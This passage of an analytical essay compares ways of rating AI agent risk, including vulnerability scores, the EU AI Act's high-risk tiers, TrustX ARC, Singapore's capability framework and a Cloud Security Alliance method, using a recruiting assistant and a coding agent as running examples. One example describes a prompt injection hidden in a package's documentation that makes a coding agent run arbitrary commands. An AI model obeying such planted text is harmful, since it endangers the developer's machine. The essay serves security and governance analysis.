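| Likelihood | Not in the base score | A multiplier for how far attackers have got | Lawmakers considered it when they chose the listed uses |
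| Who decides | A vendor, a public database or the company's own analysts | Usually the company's own analysts | The provider, subject to national authorities and the courts |
| When it changes | When someone learns more about the flaw | When the flaw, the agent or its safeguards change | When the purpose or the law changes |
| What follows | Whatever the company's repair policy requires | The same, and perhaps limits on the agent | Legal duties, with fines for breaking them |

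### Two cases that rule out a conversion

Suppose the recruiting company fixes every flaw it knows about. The mail tool now writes only to the address on an applicant's file, the personnel search is off while an application is open, and the latest round of attacks exposed no new flaws. An analyst then has no open flaw to score, but the assistant is still legally high-risk because it ranks applicants.

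A software firm might use a coding agent to maintain a stock-control program. A sentence hidden in a public package's documentation could make the agent run any command on the developer's computer. If the attack works over the network without privileges or user interaction, and all three kinds of damage are High, the flaw scores 9.8 in CVSS v3.1, which is Critical. Writing stock-control software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the agent stays outside the high-risk tier unless its vendor has also offered it for a listed use, such as rating programmers' performance.

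No cut-off score would classify both the coding agent and the recruiting assistant correctly. A rule that classified every system with a Critical flaw as high-risk would include the coding agent but not the recruiting assistant. A cut-off low enough to include the recruiting assistant, which has no open flaws, would include every other system too.

An agent's legal tier does not determine the security scores of its flaws. If a vendor changes its terms to exclude recruitment, its office agent may leave the high-risk tier, but a flaw that leaks the user's files keeps the same CVSS base score.

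### Security findings as legal evidence

As part of its risk management, the provider of a high-risk system can use security findings to help show that it has met its testing and cybersecurity duties. The recruiting assistant's provider could record each flaw with its score, repair date and retest result. Injection tests that stayed within a maximum failure rate set beforehand would strengthen its case.

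The legal tier, in turn, affects how much testing an agent gets and what it is tested for. A company that tests only where it could lose money may do little about unfair rankings, since most of the harm falls on applicants. In the high-risk tier, the provider has to consider that harm even if it costs the company nothing.

Suppose the provider instead sends the authority only a list of scores, none above 6.9. The authority could not learn several things from it:

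- how many attacks the testers tried, and whether they revised the ones that failed
- how often the successful attacks worked
- whether the assistant treats applicants unfairly when nobody is attacking it
- whether the recruiter can notice a bad ranking and overrule it

A Medium AIVSS score may belong to a moderate flaw, or to a severe one whose score an analyst lowered because of strong safeguards. To tell which, the authority would need the CVSS answers, the ten factors and the evidence that the safeguards work.

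OWASP recommends that companies also set their own tiers. A committee from security, privacy and engineering rates each agent High, Moderate or Low, using AIVSS scores and "qualitative judgment". The rating determines how thoroughly the company reviews and tests the agent before release, and whether senior managers have to approve it. OWASP doesn't explain how to combine many flaw scores into one rating, and it warns against averaging them. If a committee used the highest score, an agent's rating would fall after each major repair. That could be sensible for a release decision, but the agent's legal tier would stay the same.

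### TrustX ARC

Other frameworks rate the agent itself rather than its flaws. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes one for agents that companies build themselves. The company rates its agent 1, 2 or 3 on twelve dimensions, including how sensitive its data is, whether its actions are reversible, how long it keeps a memory and which routes data can leave by. The company also assigns the agent one of five autonomy levels, from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch.

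The ratings lead to a tier as follows:

- Tier 3 (high): any dimension is 3, or the autonomy level is L5.
- Tier 2 (medium): the highest dimension is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Levels L3 and L4 can also lift a borderline agent into this tier.
- Tier 1 (low): every dimension is 1 and the average is below 1.5.

The average never changes an agent's tier, although Liu and colleagues call this a weighting formula and say the average helps to separate medium from low. An average of 1.5 requires at least one dimension above 1, and that already puts the agent in Tier 2 or 3. The equal weights of the twelve dimensions therefore make no difference either.

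One worked example classifies a decision-support system, such as a tool that advises doctors. The system scores 3 for data sensitivity, 2 each for decision scope, blast radius and aggregation risk (harm from combining data), and 1 for each of the other eight dimensions. The total is 17 and the average is 1.42. The single 3 puts the system in Tier 3, although a person makes every final decision.

Liu and colleagues justify this strictness by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. This is reasonable for a first screening, but it puts many agents in the top tier. Of the 3^12 = 531,441 possible sets of ratings, one leads to Tier 1, 4,095 lead to Tier 2, and the remaining 99 percent lead to Tier 3. Real agents aren't spread evenly over these combinations, but four of the paper's seven example agents are in Tier 3 and none is in Tier 1.

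When the highest rating sets the tier, one wrong rating can change it. Liu and colleagues rate their transaction agent 1 for action authority, which the rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. Yet they define these agents by their ability to carry out financial or commercial actions, and the rubric gives 3 for full authority to execute transactions. A 3 would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. They also expect a simple code-completion tool to be in Tier 1, but they classify one as Tier 2 because it remembers the session and reads confidential code.

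The recruiting assistant would be in TrustX ARC's Tier 3 if the company counts personal data as regulated. A version that only stored CVs and booked interviews would be in the same tier, although it could qualify for an exemption under the AI Act. TrustX ARC and the Act give matching results for the original assistant, but the TrustX ARC result is based on the data the assistant handles and the Act's on the job it does.

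### The Agentic Risk and Capability framework

A separate framework with the same abbreviation comes from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) start from capabilities, meaning the actions a system can take on its own, such as running code, making payments or sending official messages. They analyze capabilities rather than tools because many search tools do the same thing, while one GitHub connector can do many different things.

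The organisation keeps a register of risks. Each risk comes from a capability, a component (such as the model or its memory) or the system's design, and has a failure mode and a resulting harm. The failure modes are a mistake by the agent, manipulation from outside, and a faulty tool or resource. The harms include biased decisions, so an unfair ranking can go in the register even if no attacker caused it.

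For each agent, the organisation selects the risks that apply and rates their impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. It then has to treat those that reach its own thresholds on both scales. Khoo and colleagues give two invented examples:

| Agent | Risks that apply | Thresholds (impact, likelihood) | Risks left to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research assistant that searches the web | 38 | 3 and 4 | 10 |
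| A coding agent that builds and deploys simple apps | 48 | 3 and 3 | 25 |

The coding agent has more risks left partly because it can do more and partly because its company chose a lower likelihood threshold, so the two agents' final counts aren't directly comparable.

Requiring a risk to meet both thresholds can also exclude severe risks. Suppose the recruiting company used the research assistant's thresholds and rated a leak of its personnel files 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood. It would remove the leak from its list but keep an invitation to the wrong person, rated 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. A company can avoid this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems.

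The framework produces a list of risks, each with recommended safeguards, rather than a single tier for the whole agent. This gives developers more to act on than a rating of "high" would. The framework also considers how the agent is used. Khoo and colleagues advise rating impact higher for systems involved in hiring, for example. In this respect, the framework is closer to the AI Act than TrustX ARC is.

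### The Cloud Security Alliance's assessment

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) comes from an industry body that publishes security guidance for cloud services. It starts from the worst that could happen if an AI system made a mistake or someone misused it. The company rates four elements and multiplies them:

Risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

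Criticality is how much the business depends on the system, permission is what the system can read and change, and impact is the greatest plausible harm from one failure.

The document describes a five-point scale, but its scoring table runs from 1 to 3. An agent that can change access rules in a live system gets ratings of 3, 2, 3 and 3, which multiply to 54, but the document gives the score as 48. No four ratings from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. The same figure appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), an article that introduced the method two weeks before the document was published.

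On the three-point scale, the recruiting assistant might get 2 for criticality, 3 for autonomy, 2 for permission and 2 for impact.

2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24

If a recruiter had to approve every message, autonomy might fall to 2 and the score to 16. The Cloud Security Alliance presents such large drops as an advantage because companies can see the benefit of better safeguards. But the size of the drop comes from assigning 1, 2 and 3 to ordered categories, much as CVSS assigns its weights, and nobody has shown that approval removes a third of the risk.

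Multiplying the ratings also means that a system with one high rating can get a low score. A system rated 3 for impact and 1 for everything else scores 3 out of a possible 81, while one rated 2 for everything scores 16. Under the TrustX rule, a single 3 would put a system in the top tier.

The document has low, medium and high tiers but no cut-off scores for them, so a company has to choose a tier by comparing its system with the descriptions. The tier determines how many safeguards the system needs from the alliance's AI Controls Matrix. The current version of the matrix, released in June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

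The alliance suggests using its tiers to anticipate where the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply. This would mislead the recruiting company. The assessment lists a CV-screening tool as medium risk because staff can review its recommendations and correct mistakes, but it later notes that the Act treats employment decisions as high-risk and says the framework does too. It also suggests that a company could show regulators that it rated a system medium and applied 150 of the controls. An EU authority would still expect a CV-screening tool to meet the high-risk requirements.

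The two contrasting cases come out differently under each method:

| Method | Recruiting assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk | Outside the high-risk tier |
| TrustX ARC | Tier 3 (high) | Tier 2 or 3 if it works through long tasks alone; Tier 3 if it can reach live systems |
| Agentic Risk and Capability framework | No tier; a list of risks | No tier; a list of risks |
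| Cloud Security Alliance | Medium, going by its CV-screening example | Low if developers review its code; no example for one that runs commands |

### Whether anyone validated the ratings

None of the three frameworks comes with evidence that its ratings predict harm. Liu and colleagues describe their scores as illustrative and acknowledge that different users may read the rubric differently, but they report no test of how often this happens. The Cloud Security Alliance gives examples without explaining why the four elements should count equally. Khoo and colleagues use thresholds instead of weights, and leave validating their risks and safeguards to future work. They recommend keeping only risks that research or real cases support, which gives some protection against imaginary risks but doesn't show that a risk rated 4 for likelihood is more likely than one rated 3.

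Even a simple validation would be useful. Several people could separately rate the same thirty agents to see whether they assign the same tiers. The organisation could then record incidents for a year and check whether top-tier agents had more of them, or worse ones. The result would need careful interpretation, because top-tier agents also get the most safeguards, which would reduce the number of incidents, and the closest monitoring, which would increase the number that people notice.

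### What a crosswalk establishes

Companies that face several frameworks often use a crosswalk, a table that matches items in one document with items in another. OWASP matches AIVSS with the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. It puts assigning roles for scoring under "govern", listing an agent's risks under "map", scoring them under "measure", and deciding what to fix under "manage". The match is fair, but almost any orderly method of scoring flaws would fit the same four functions, so it is not evidence that AIVSS scores are accurate.

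The conclusions a crosswalk can support depend on how it describes each match. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's approach. In a plain crosswalk, a match means only that two items are related. They may be equivalent, one may be a small part of the other, or they may overlap, so readers have to study both documents to find out which.

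Scarfone and colleagues recommend more informative kinds of mapping. In a supportive mapping, the author records whether one item helps to achieve another, and whether it does so as an example, a necessary part or a prerequisite. In a set-theory mapping, the author records whether one item equals another, contains it, falls within it or overlaps with it. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* (2026) applies this method to the Act.

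Suppose a company matches its own rule, "test every agent for prompt injection", with the Act's requirement for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The two overlap, but the company could follow its rule without ever checking whether the agent's rankings are accurate. Even if the wording matched exactly, that would not show that the company had run the tests or that the agent had passed them.

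Inferring a match from a chain of other matches is even less reliable. The injection rule overlaps with the Act's requirement, which also overlaps with a rule about measuring accuracy, but the two rules have nothing in common. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that a relationship means the same thing in different mappings.

There are now so many crosswalks that someone could chain them together to get from an AIVSS score to an article of the AI Act, but this would not show that the agent complies with it. OWASP published a crosswalk between AIVSS and AIUC-1, a standard for certifying agents that the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* connects AIUC-1 to the AI Controls Matrix. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks,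 including the AI Act.

AIUC-1 certification combines adversarial testing with a structured audit, according to *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a page from BSI, the British standards body. The test results could be useful evidence for a regulator. But AIUC-1 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a certificate doesn't bring a presumption of conformity.

Crosswalks are most useful for finding gaps. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) compares the AIUC-1 standard with OWASP's list of ten risks for agents and identifies eight areas where the standard may need new or broader requirements, including agent identity and containing an agent while it runs. A company certified under AIUC-1 could use these areas to decide what else to test.

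Crosswalks also go out of date. The alliance's mapping covers version 1.0 of its matrix, which version 1.1 has replaced. The Secure Controls Framework's mapping dates from March 2026, four months before the Digital Omnibus amended the Act.

### One shared scale or separate measures

The main arguments for a single scale are practical. A company with one budget has to decide whether to spend the next month repairing its coding agent or documenting its recruiting assistant. Managers who see a CVSS score, an in-house tier and a legal classification side by side may not know which matters most. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that common tiers would also give buyers, suppliers and regulators a shared language. A single scale would also make it easier to spot an agent that nobody had assessed.

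Combining security scores and legal tiers into one number discards the information people need to act. Suppose a company gave each agent 10 points if it was legally high-risk and 0 otherwise, then averaged this with the agent's highest open CVSS score. The recruiting assistant, which is high-risk but has no known open flaws, would get 5.0. The coding agent, which is not high-risk but has a Critical flaw scored 9.8, would get 4.9. The scores are almost equal, yet the coding agent needs an urgent repair, while the recruiting assistant needs documentation, human oversight and tests for unfair rankings.

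A combined score would also let a company offset one obligation with another. Repairing flaws would lower the assistant's total without changing the legal duties that apply to it. The Cloud Security Alliance recognises a similar problem in its own method and advises companies to keep the four ratings as well as the total, because two systems with the same total can have very different weaknesses.

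Expected monetary loss is a better common unit for the budget decision because it means the same thing for both agents. But a provider can't use it to justify skipping a legal duty, even one that costs more than the harm it prevents.

Keeping the measures separate seems better, though a company can still put them on one page. For each agent, the page could show the legal tier and the reason for it, the open flaws with the answers that produced their scores, and the measured failure rates with the number of attempts. If the company also wants in-house tiers, it should name them something like A, B and C, so that nobody mistakes an in-house "medium" for the recruiting assistant's legal tier.
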